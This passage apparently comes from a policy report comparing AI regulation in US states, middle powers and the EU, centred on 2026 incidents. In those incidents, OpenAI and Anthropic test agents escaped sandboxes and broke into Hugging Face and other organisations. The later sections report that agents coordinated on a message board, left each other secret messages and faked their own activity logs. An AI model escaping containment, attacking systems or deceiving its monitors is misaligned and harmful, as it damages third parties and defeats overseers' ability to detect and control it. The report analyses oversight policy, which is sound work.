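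Independence is hard to secure because testing frontier models is expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models when it investigated the company's agents after they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's findings were biased, and a nonprofit might not have managed the work without the free access. But SB 813 mostly addresses fees and control, so California's agency will also have to decide how to treat such access.

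Illinois's audit duty begins on California's deadline for publishing its criteria, so developers may have to choose their first auditors before California has designated any. Newsom has ordered officials to speed up implementation of both California laws, which might help.

### California's proposals of November 2026

On 18 November Newsom published recommendations for much stricter rules, none of which is law yet. Four experts advised on them under an executive order he issued in September: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Varona (2026) describes the aim as closing a "gap" in federal oversight.

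According to Random Lengths News, the report proposes that:

- the state, rather than each company, should set baseline safety standards, and independent organisations should test models throughout training, development and deployment;
- companies should report more kinds of incident;
- companies should have verified plans for shutting down a model, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
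- the state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

State-set standards would fix the main weakness of SB 53, which is that each developer chooses the rules it must later follow. They would also require California to decide how much risk is acceptable, which lawmakers elsewhere have mostly left to companies. The state would need many more specialists to do that well. A cap on self-improvement would face the same measurement problem as the SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth.

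The shutdown power would revive an idea from SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. CSIS notes that the bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and that this was one of its most controversial provisions. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included the requirement. Newsom's support for a shutdown power now suggests that the incidents of 2026 changed what politicians consider reasonable. But he leaves office in early January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide whether any of this becomes law.

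### The dispute over federal override

The Trump administration and some members of Congress want one national rule to replace state AI laws. In 2025 they tried to put a ten-year ban on state AI legislation into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99–1 that July to remove the ban.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, creating an AI litigation task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration needs a court victory or an act of Congress to block one. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that month despite the threat of lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

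The threat may have had more effect in other states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) credits the order with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. The commentary gives no evidence that the order caused each change, and legislators may have had other reasons. Illinois still passed the strictest of the three frontier laws seven months after the order.

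In March 2026, the White House again asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state laws. The bills that followed differ on how much state law they would replace, and none had passed by early December. In late November, Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, still listed California's act as in force and New York's as due to take effect in January. A broad override without strong federal duties looks unlikely to pass the next Congress, because Democrats will control both houses.

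The states have also prepared for a federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and California and New York can accept a report filed under an equivalent federal rule in place of their own incident report. Illinois would let a federal rule replace more of its act, but only if that rule also required independent audits.

### One national rule or several

State legislatures introduced about 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and passed about 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Opponents of state regulation argue that companies can't sensibly follow dozens of different rules for a product they sell nationwide, and that small companies suffer most because they have fewer lawyers. They also object that a few large states end up deciding policy for everyone. They say that a model has national effects, and that the federal government knows far more than a state about foreign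 threats and competition with China.

The complaint about cost is weaker for the frontier laws than for state AI law as a whole. The heavier duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and the three acts are so similar that a developer can largely write one framework for all of them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that they set "a de facto national compliance standard". The remaining differences are mostly administrative. After a serious incident, a developer might have to notify three states under two different deadlines. New York and Illinois also require it to file a statement about its owners and help pay for oversight.

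The three states' laws are similar partly because New York weakened its own. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation (previously $10 million) and $3 million for each later one (previously $30 million). The laws may not stay this similar. If California adopted its November proposals, a developer there would face state safety standards and possible shutdown orders that don't exist in New York or Illinois, which would considerably strengthen the argument for a single federal rule.

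CSIS argues for letting states continue to legislate, describing them as test beds whose experience can inform a federal law. Some evidence supports this. After California's SB 1047 failed and the more modest SB 53 passed, New York moved its law closer to California's, and Illinois added the audit requirement that both states had dropped. Connecticut has tried a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. In Congress, the bipartisan draft of June 2026 borrowed heavily from the three states' approach.

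So far, though, the states have mostly tested which rules can pass a legislature. CSIS finds that the most burdensome proposals failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law. Judging which rules reduce risk will require audit results and incident reports. California's first incident summary could appear in January 2027, but New York's is not due until 2028 and Illinois's not until 2029. If Congress overrides the state laws before the New York and Illinois summaries appear, it will not know how well most of the laws worked.

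## What do countries without a leading AI developer do?

California can write rules for frontier developers because several of the largest have their headquarters there. Most governments have no such company in their territory. In the debate about AI, a *middle power* is a country or bloc with a sizeable economy or regional influence but no frontier developer of its own. It has to govern models trained abroad by foreign companies that it can't license.

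A country without a leading AI developer may also struggle to get the models at all. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its initial list of approved users included no firm or government outside the United States, according to Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*. Britain's institute did test the model, but by late May a handful of American firms had a two-month head start in using it. A government in this position may worry both that a foreign model is dangerous and that it will be refused access to the next one. The second worry gives it a reason to go easy on the developer. The Indian Express reported in September that many countries were waiting to see what the United States and China do.

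### What twenty middle powers have adopted

In an August 2026 working paper, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues reviewed the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Britain, South Korea, Brazil and Kenya.

The researchers coded individual provisions rather than whole documents, because a single act can contain both a strict duty and a vague recommendation. For each provision, they recorded who has to do what, whether the document is legally binding, and the consequences of ignoring the provision. They included documents that defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or that dealt with risks particular to such models, but excluded defence. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded that as a result.

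The search, which closed on 30 July 2026, found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas the researchers examined (the paper's conclusion gives fifteen, leaving out subnational governments). But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of these binding provisions, and ten jurisdictions have none of their own.

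| Area | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Assessing systemic risk | Fewer than a quarter of provisions require anyone to send the assessment to a named authority |
| Evaluating models and checking claims about them | 6 of 136 provisions are in binding law; about two-thirds provide for self-assessment |
| Banning uses or capabilities | 56% of 127 prohibitions don't say who would notice a breach |
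| Reporting serious incidents | 3 of 27 provisions state both a deadline and a consequence for failing to report |

The abstract says that only the EU places a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models, but the body of the paper also counts Article 30 of South Korea's act. The EU also requires providers to report serious AI incidents, and the study found no such binding duty in force elsewhere.

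Most middle powers instead regulate organisations they already supervise. In February 2026, for example, the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance telling banks to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. The guidance isn't legally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. About four in five of the 144 public bodies in the study existed before they took on AI.

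Using an existing regulator is quick because nobody has to set up a new one, but reporting duties still apply only to the events that existing rules cover. A bank may have to report fraud or a data leak, but it might not have to report a model that deceives its operators without causing either.

Schwab and colleagues also found that eleven jurisdictions have a body for evaluating AI, and that only the EU's AI Office can act on the results. The others, including Britain's capable institute, can't order a fix.

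Some of the strictest proposals come from countries with small AI industries. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would place mandatory duties on AI providers, but none had passed when the study closed. Two Chilean experts told the researchers they did not expect Chile's bill to advance in its present form.

The study's numbers have limits. Its categories come partly from the EU's AI Act, so the EU was likely to do well. Counting provisions favors governments that publish a lot, and the researchers coded what documents require without checking whether anyone complies. They used Anthropic's Claude to find and code many of the provisions, though a researcher checked every record against the original text. The data stop three days before the EU's enforcement powers began and don't include Australia's later plans for mandatory rules.

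### Guidance in Japan, testing tools in Singapore

According to Prabhakar and colleagues, Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government issue guidance, request information and publish findings, but sets no penalties for private companies. Schwab and colleagues list no binding Japanese provision on general-purpose AI, despite the Act.

That probably understates the pressure on companies in Japan. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of government guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers on national-security grounds, which named no supplier, though everyone understood which one it was about. This is one person's account, and it is more convincing for a firm that depends on Japanese ministries than for a laboratory in San Francisco.

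Government purchasing gives Japan more direct influence over foreign developers. Under a guideline updated in June 2026, public bodies that buy generative AI use check sheets that require testing. They verify a system before releasing it and again after a major update to the underlying model. A developer that wants the contract has to produce evidence about its product, wherever it trained the model, but other developers can ignore these requirements. Public bodies must also report AI incidents to another part of the government, so the state should at least learn when its own systems fail.

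Singapore has focused on showing companies how to test AI systems. Its AI Verify framework lists specific technical attacks for testers to try, which few official toolkits do, and a 2026 starter kit covers applications built on language models. Its framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, advises companies to limit what an agent can do and to keep people accountable for it. In April 2025, Singapore also hosted a conference of more than 100 AI experts from several countries, including the United States and China. They produced a shared list of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus.

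These tools help companies that want to test their products but don't know where to start. None of them requires a company to test anything. In a 2024 framework, Singapore's government suggested a baseline of required safety tests, with accreditation for testers to follow later. It also recommended that companies report incidents above a certain level of seriousness, but did not set that level. In its 2023 national strategy, the government committed itself to testing frontier models. Schwab and colleagues call this the country's only firm commitment on evaluation, and it applies to the state rather than to companies.

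Singapore's framework covers AI that generates content, a loose definition that includes a small image generator but could miss a highly capable model that does something else. This matters little while compliance is voluntary, but Singapore would have to revise the definition before making its tests compulsory.

### Guidelines in India, new bills in Canada

India's AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, recommend that a human approve critical actions before an AI system takes them. They also propose a national database where organisations could report AI incidents without fear of punishment. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that deliberately left out penalties. The idea is sensible, and aviation authorities have long used a similar system to learn about near misses. Such reporting works better for honest mistakes than for serious ones that a company has a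 commercial reason to hide.

India has some stricter rules for particular problems. The national computer emergency team asks organisations to report certain attacks within six hours, including those that use AI to exploit a weakness. Rules issued in February 2026 require online platforms to report some illegal AI-generated material, and a platform that fails to act loses its legal protection from liability for what users post. The February rules are the only binding Indian rules in the study, and they apply to platforms rather than developers.

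India's AI safety institute, announced in January 2025, is a network in which a central hub gives research projects to universities and other partners. This helps in a large country with expertise spread across many institutions. But Schwab and colleagues list it among the institutes without enforcement powers, and it may be harder for a network than for a single laboratory to convince a developer that its unreleased model will be secure. India also hosted the New Delhi summit.

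Canada came closest of the four to a comprehensive law. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, would have placed duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" systems. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session. That left Canada with a voluntary code from 2023. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

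Canada's government published a new strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026. It included C$50 million for the country's AI Safety Institute, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). The institute has since dropped "safety" from its name, much as the international network did, and is now the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute. The National Research Council has also advertised for people to evaluate frontier models. The Canadian expert did not expect a general AI law and attributed this to the government's interest in commercialising the technology.

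Canada is moving towards binding rules on chatbots. Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June, would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. They would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have procedures for conversations that involve suicide, self-harm or violence (paNOW, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026). Campaigner Wyatt Tessari L'Allié called the bill an important first step whose effect would depend on the details. Computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown wanted the government to do more about chatbots' tendency to flatter users (Ridder, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, 2026).

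Evan Solomon, the AI minister, also wants a Canadian Digital Safety Commission that could issue binding orders. Its fines could reach C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, according to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*. Solomon spoke of "billions of dollars in fines", but a 3% fine exceeds C$1 billion only for companies with annual revenue above about C$33 billion, as the largest technology companies have. The rules described so far are about privacy and harm to users, not a model's ability to break into computer networks.

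Canada still relies on research and diplomacy to address severe risks. It and Germany are putting up to C$300 million into LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada's contribution is C$150 million, according to Global News' *Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety, minister says*. That is three times what the strategy gave the institute. It may take years to learn whether the research works.

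Prime Minister Mark Carney has also proposed an international "technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reported on 22 September that Solomon had discussed the board with his G7 counterparts and that it would evaluate models before release. It did not yet exist. Like the British institute, it would need developers to hand over their models. The United States, a G7 member, is the only government that could order most of them to do so, but President Trump told the UN in September that the country would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

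### Can middle powers influence frontier developers?

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks that governments without a leading AI developer should stop trying to regulate foreign ones. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he writes that a middle power's main leverage is its market. If a company has to change a model to sell it in Europe, and can't afford to build a separate one, the European rule changes the model everywhere. Leicht grants that this worked for the EU's privacy law, because mid-level officials negotiated the rules before many politicians took an interest. But AI gets far more attention, he argues, and a developer that finds a foreign rule too burdensome can ask the American government for help. The foreign government then has to fear retaliation.

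He thinks treaties have even less chance, since the UN can't force a major power to accept limits on its AI industry. He also argues that the attempt does damage, because a country that uses its bargaining power with Washington to obtain safety rules can't use it for other national interests, and because American opponents of regulation can then describe AI safety as a European import.

Leicht would rather have middle powers prepare for models they can't control. Criminals may use AI against rich countries with weak defences, so those countries should invest in protecting themselves. Their workers may also lose income to American companies that their governments can't tax. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers could even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

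His advice on building AI is less clear. In his July essay, he warns that countries that block American models to protect inferior domestic ones will fall steadily behind. But he told interviewer Tom Reed that allied democracies should build frontier models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. A joint project is different from a protected national champion, but $125 billion a year is a lot to ask of governments whose safety institutes get tens of millions.

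In partial reply, Schwab and colleagues say that middle powers are already doing what Leicht recommends. Most of the measures these countries have adopted concern how people buy, deploy and use AI. Schwab and colleagues also suggest that governments can close many gaps without waiting for a treaty. For example, they could give their testing institutes' findings legal consequences, or name someone to detect breaches of an existing ban. The Dubai International Financial Centre did something similar in 2026, when it added a certification scheme to its 2023 prohibitions. Countries could also share incident records with the EU's AI Office, which can demand answers from developers.

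Oxford Law Blogs (2024) argues that even small jurisdictions have a real chance of enforcing their own rules on AI deployment, because many organisations deploy models in many places. These jurisdictions lacked that chance with large online platforms. They could also coordinate with each other.

The reply addresses only part of Leicht's argument. Dubai's scheme covers AI systems that process personal data in a financial free zone, and it does not show that a small jurisdiction could make OpenAI delay a model. A Canadian or Japanese institute with new powers could probably restrict a product's sale in its own country, but the developer might leave that market or sell there later, which is a serious threat to a country already worried about access.

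Leicht is less persuasive about information. The EU has obtained incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic and answers to formal requests, so a government outside the United States can learn things that developers might not have volunteered. He calls the safety chapter of the EU's code "a very effective implementation tool", though he doubts that it adds much to California's SB 53. His main prediction, that enforcement will collapse once it becomes expensive for a developer, is untested because the Commission has not yet ordered a developer to do anything expensive. The EU is also unusually large for a middle power, so its success in getting answers doesn't mean that Singapore could do the same.

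Acting together might help these countries. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* accepts that if much of the world adopted rules that slowed the spread of AI, investment would become less ambitious, even if the American and Chinese markets could sustain further progress. Less ambitious investment would not necessarily make models safer, but it would give developers a reason to negotiate. Shared conditions on government purchases may be the easiest place to begin, since governments already decide what they buy.

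Leicht writes that purchasing rules in large parts of Europe and East Asia already favour domestic models, but Schwab and colleagues found no such rule among their 101 documents. Both could be right, because the study may well have left out industrial policies that never mention AI safety. Japan's guideline is the better model for cooperation, since it calls for evidence from suppliers regardless of where they come from, and several countries could adopt the same tests without starting a trade dispute.

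In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, the Australian Institute of International Affairs concedes that middle powers can't enforce a pause in AI development but argues that they can play another role by drafting standards that rival powers would not propose to each other. Singapore's research conference is a small example, since it got Chinese and American scientists to agree on what needs study. However, scientists reach agreement much more easily than governments do, and this agreement places no burden on the companies.

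Rules on deployment protect people only from the AI that their own hospitals, banks and ministries have chosen to use, a further weakness that neither Leicht nor the study fully resolves. An agent that escaped from a laboratory abroad could attack a Canadian hospital that had never bought the developer's products, and Canada's purchasing rules would not prevent it. The better cyber defences that Leicht recommends would limit the damage. Making an escape less likely would require changing how the laboratory tests its models, and most middle powers have no legal means of influencing that.

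## What did each approach do when AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026?

On 16 July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The company had contained the attack and told law enforcement, but could not identify who was responsible or which model the attacker had used, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). Five days later OpenAI announced that the attackers were its own agents. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills internally with the usual safety filters switched off, and they had escaped from a test environment that should have had no internet access.

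At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. Irregular, the company running the tests, had mistakenly given the models real internet access instead of confining them to a simulation, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The models then used fairly simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen also cited incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

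No government prevented these break-ins, but the responses can be compared by what each authority found out, whether the companies had to report the break-ins to it, and what it did next.

| Authority | Did companies have to report? | Could it demand answers? | What it did by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, though lawyers dispute how far this covers unreleased models | Yes, from 2 August | Sent general questions in August and questions about the incidents in November |
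| UK data regulator | No duty specific to AI | About personal data | Monitored developments |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | Published research on agents' unauthorised actions |
| US Federal Trade Commission | No duty specific to AI | About harm to consumers | Ran an industry-wide probe |
| California's emergency office | Only if the incident met SB 53's definition | No | Decided that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify |
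| California's attorney general | No | Yes, by subpoena | Subpoenaed OpenAI |
| Other state attorneys general | No | Through investigations and the courts | Told OpenAI to keep its records; Florida's asked a court to restrict its work |

### The reports to the European Commission

The AI Act's reporting duty already applied in July, although the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office as well as to the public. Anthropic also filed a report. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company to stay quiet.

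Virkkunen admitted that the Commission still learned of some cases from the press. She told ECO that the companies, and not only these two, were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. The Hugging Face breach supports her explanation. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company identified its own agents as the attackers on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach. A reporting duty therefore depends on developers monitoring their own tests well enough to notice an escape.

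In May, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, but this became public only in early September, when Reuters linked the incident to the company. The Commission says OpenAI has filed an incident report, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but nobody has explained which obligation the company was meeting. Nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so it is unclear whether any of the deadlines in the EU's code applied. OpenAI may have reported the incident out of caution rather than legal duty.

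### Why the next breach might not be reportable

In their October analysis for Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be, because Article 2(8) exempts research before release. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* points out that the affected model was unreleased and the evaluation internal. OpenAI described the model mainly responsible as an internal research model. Read literally, the exemption could let a company lose control of its most capable model without having to report it to anyone in Europe.

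The Hugging Face case was easier to bring under the AI Act than the next one might be. OpenAI's agents ran on the secret research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, the reporting duty applied to it. The agents also did damage outside the laboratory. A Commission official, quoted by Punto Informatico, said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

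An incident without those features could fall outside the law. If an unreleased model took over part of its developer's own network and an engineer stopped it before it reached anyone else, regulators would very much want to know, but on the official's reading the AI Act would not apply. The Act might also not apply to an agent that attacked only organisations outside Europe.

The official's reading also makes it hard to hold a company responsible for the most important mistake, failing to build a secure test environment. If the act applies only once the model has escaped, the company arguably had no duty under it to build one beforehand. The theory from Bloomberg's sources, that an escape shows a failure of risk assessment, would let the Commission punish poor preparation as well as late reporting. But that theory is hard to reconcile with an official's assurance, which a company's lawyers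 would cite, that the rules don't apply to testing.

### How often the Commission asked about the incidents

Press reports give several dates for the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but most of the evidence fits two rounds. The first was the batch of general requests in August, whose recipients the Commission did not name at the time. On 9 October, dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had now named OpenAI and Anthropic, and had said that several Chinese companies had also been asked. She therefore seems to have been giving details of the earlier requests rather than announcing a new round. She met the Commission's scientific panel on the same day, which may have added to the confusion.

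The second round went to OpenAI and Anthropic on Friday 6 November and dealt specifically with the escapes. Virkkunen told ECO a few days later that the AI Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, and which models were involved. KultureGeek reports that the Commission also wanted to know how the companies had changed their risk assessments since the summer.

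Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, dates the incident questions to October instead. Virkkunen's account is better evidence because she spoke on the record within days of the event. KultureGeek also counts two requests to each company and reports that the replies arrived on 24 November.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open a formal investigation into the two companies, but that this could slip to January. The Commission confirmed only its requests, though several outlets wrote that it was already investigating the companies or was about to. Opening proceedings would show that the Commission was prepared to risk a quarrel with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. It would not establish that either company had broken the law.

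### Britain watched and studied

No British law required OpenAI or Anthropic to tell the government about their escaped agents. The Information Commissioner's Office said it was aware of the incidents and was "monitoring developments closely", according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation*. It also said it was regularly in touch with both companies. But its remit is personal data, so it would have no authority over an agent that took over a network without touching anyone's personal information. When Hugging Face first disclosed the breach, the company was still working out whether the attackers had reached any customer data.

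The AI Security Institute had the right expertise but no power to investigate. It contributed through its August research, in which it recorded agents acting without permission in its own tests. That work helps explain how such behaviour arises, but it can't establish what went wrong at OpenAI, because only OpenAI had the records.

AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Reuters that he would consider regulation to require testing before deployment if it became necessary. This was an odd remedy for these incidents, which happened during such testing. More of it might have created more opportunities for an escape. A rule that addressed the problem would set conditions for the tests themselves, such as how a company isolates its agents and how quickly it must notice when one gets out. The British government moved closer to this in October, when it promised a specialist incident team and tabled its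 amendment on agents that escape control.

### Washington used its general powers

No federal AI law allowed the government to demand a report, so its agencies and committees used older powers. On 30 September, a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, told Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide probe of Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls it the first official American enforcement action to look into rogue agents. However, Axios reported that the probe began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. If so, the incidents did not prompt the probe, though they gave the commission more to investigate.

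A consumer protection agency is not well suited to this problem. Hugging Face was an outside victim of OpenAI's test rather than a customer misled about a product. The commission may find that a company made false promises about safety, but that is different from judging whether a test environment was secure enough.

Axios also reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened a probe of OpenAI over the breach. By then, members of Congress had already demanded key records from the company "to little avail", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The company, which determined from its own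 records which organisations were affected, said it had notified them.

### California's reporting law did not apply

California had OpenAI's headquarters and a reporting law already in force, so it should have been the best-placed American state to respond. But on 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

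Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had explained in July why this was likely. Nobody was hurt, so only SB 53's deception category could apply, and it has three conditions:

- The model must use deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. At that point nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
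- This must happen outside a test designed to provoke the deception. The breach arguably qualifies, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company.
- The behaviour must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest condition to meet, because the breach caused limited financial damage and was a long way from mass casualties.

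The evidence of deception became much stronger later in August, when METR reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. But Snow had given his answer sixteen days before that report. In September, a spokesperson for his office still defended the law's limits, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

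That principle is reasonable, but this was an odd incident to leave out. Arnold and Llerena object that the definition requires a developer to report only once it knows the answers that a report is supposed to help officials find. A company that hasn't yet examined its logs can't say whether its model was deceptive. They also note that even a compulsory report would need little more than the date and a short summary. *Trust but Verify*, by a Carnegie Endowment group that included Ziosi (2026), describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for future policy, and says that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. By that standard, the law failed in this incident, which was its first major test.

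State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, the vetoed SB 1047, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, which might have exposed weak controls at OpenAI. But an annual audit could easily have missed a problem that developed over a couple of months.

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but after the Hugging Face breach the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would cover the Hugging Face breach fairly well, but it might not cover the German website incident, in which the agents stole nothing, or an escape that stayed within OpenAI's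 own systems.

### Subpoenas and lawsuits from the states

State attorneys general did more than the office that receives reports under SB 53. On 3 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, fifteen of them warned its chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve the company's records, according to Mack's *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (2026). All fifteen were Republicans, so concern about the breach extended beyond politicians who normally favour regulation. Alabama, one of the states in the group, opened an official investigation, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026).

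California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation in September and had subpoenaed OpenAI by 1 October. The subpoena compels the company to provide information about the breach and other cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Bonta said developers have a responsibility to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, including during testing, and could face legal consequences if they fail. His position is simpler than the Commission's because it does not depend on whether a model was on the market. He still has to find a law that OpenAI broke, and the subpoena does not mean he has found one.

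Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went further and asked a court for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing frontier models unless an outside party oversaw the work, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. This was the most drastic official response to the incidents, and Florida has no frontier AI law like California's. A judge who granted the injunction would be setting conditions on AI research without any legislation on what those conditions should be.

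### The investigators OpenAI let in

Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face breach comes from OpenAI and the outsiders it chose to give access. OpenAI published a 38-page technical report on 26 August after working with the security company CrowdStrike, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, investigated separately and reported that around 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could communicate and that about 700 had joined the attack.

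No government published anything comparable. The investigators also disclosed facts that embarrassed OpenAI, including the faked logs, so this was more than a public relations exercise.

But OpenAI decided what METR and Redwood could investigate. It limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how competently it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

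These are close to the questions that Arnold and Llerena had said a proper report should answer: how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, whether it had seen similar behaviour before, and whether the test environment was secure enough. A company has a motive to withhold such answers from outsiders, because they could be used against it in court. Only an authority with the power to compel answers is likely to get them, so Bonta's subpoena and the Commission's November questions matter more than their dry form suggests.

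### What the comparison can show

The incidents are poor evidence about which approach prevents accidents. The breaches at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's three victims happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began, and SB 53 did not regulate how companies isolate their tests. More escapes followed in September, after those powers had begun, but the EU law had hardly had time to change how laboratories work.

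These incidents are better evidence about how governments get information. OpenAI's openness may not show that voluntary disclosure works, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and called in law enforcement, and European law arguably required a report. Nobody can tell how much OpenAI would have published if Hugging Face had never noticed the attack. The German website case is a worrying comparison, because the public didn't learn of OpenAI's part in it for about four months, and then only through a news agency.

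A purely voluntary system also gives companies a reason to say less next time. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies which volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those which don't. After OpenAI published a detailed account, it faced a subpoena, a request for an injunction and scrutiny from fifteen attorneys general. It may well have deserved all of this, but a competitor could reasonably conclude that a short statement is safer. If every developer had a duty to disclose, candid companies would be at less of a disadvantage.

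The Commission had an AI law but acted more slowly than Bonta, who used a general investigative power. It sent its questions about the incidents 108 days after OpenAI's announcement, while Bonta took about ten weeks to issue his subpoena. The AI Office did already have the companies' reports and had asked general safety questions in August. Because the answers to both remain confidential, it is impossible to judge whether the AI Office has learned more than Bonta.

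Some of that information could eventually help governments that don't require reporting themselves. Under Article 78(5) of the AI Act, the Commission can share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the United States use this provision. It would be strange for American officials to learn about accidents in the United States from an EU regulator, but this might be the quickest way to learn about incidents that fall outside SB 53.

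## Why did Australia move from voluntary arrangements to planned mandatory rules?

Australia dropped a plan for binding AI rules in 2025. On 10 November 2026 its government announced a different plan, aimed at frontier developers. In between, an OpenAI agent broke into a government health-statistics website, and the company took almost three months to tell anyone in Australia. The break-in strongly influenced the new plan, but ministers had promised legislation before they knew about it.

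### The guardrails Australia abandoned

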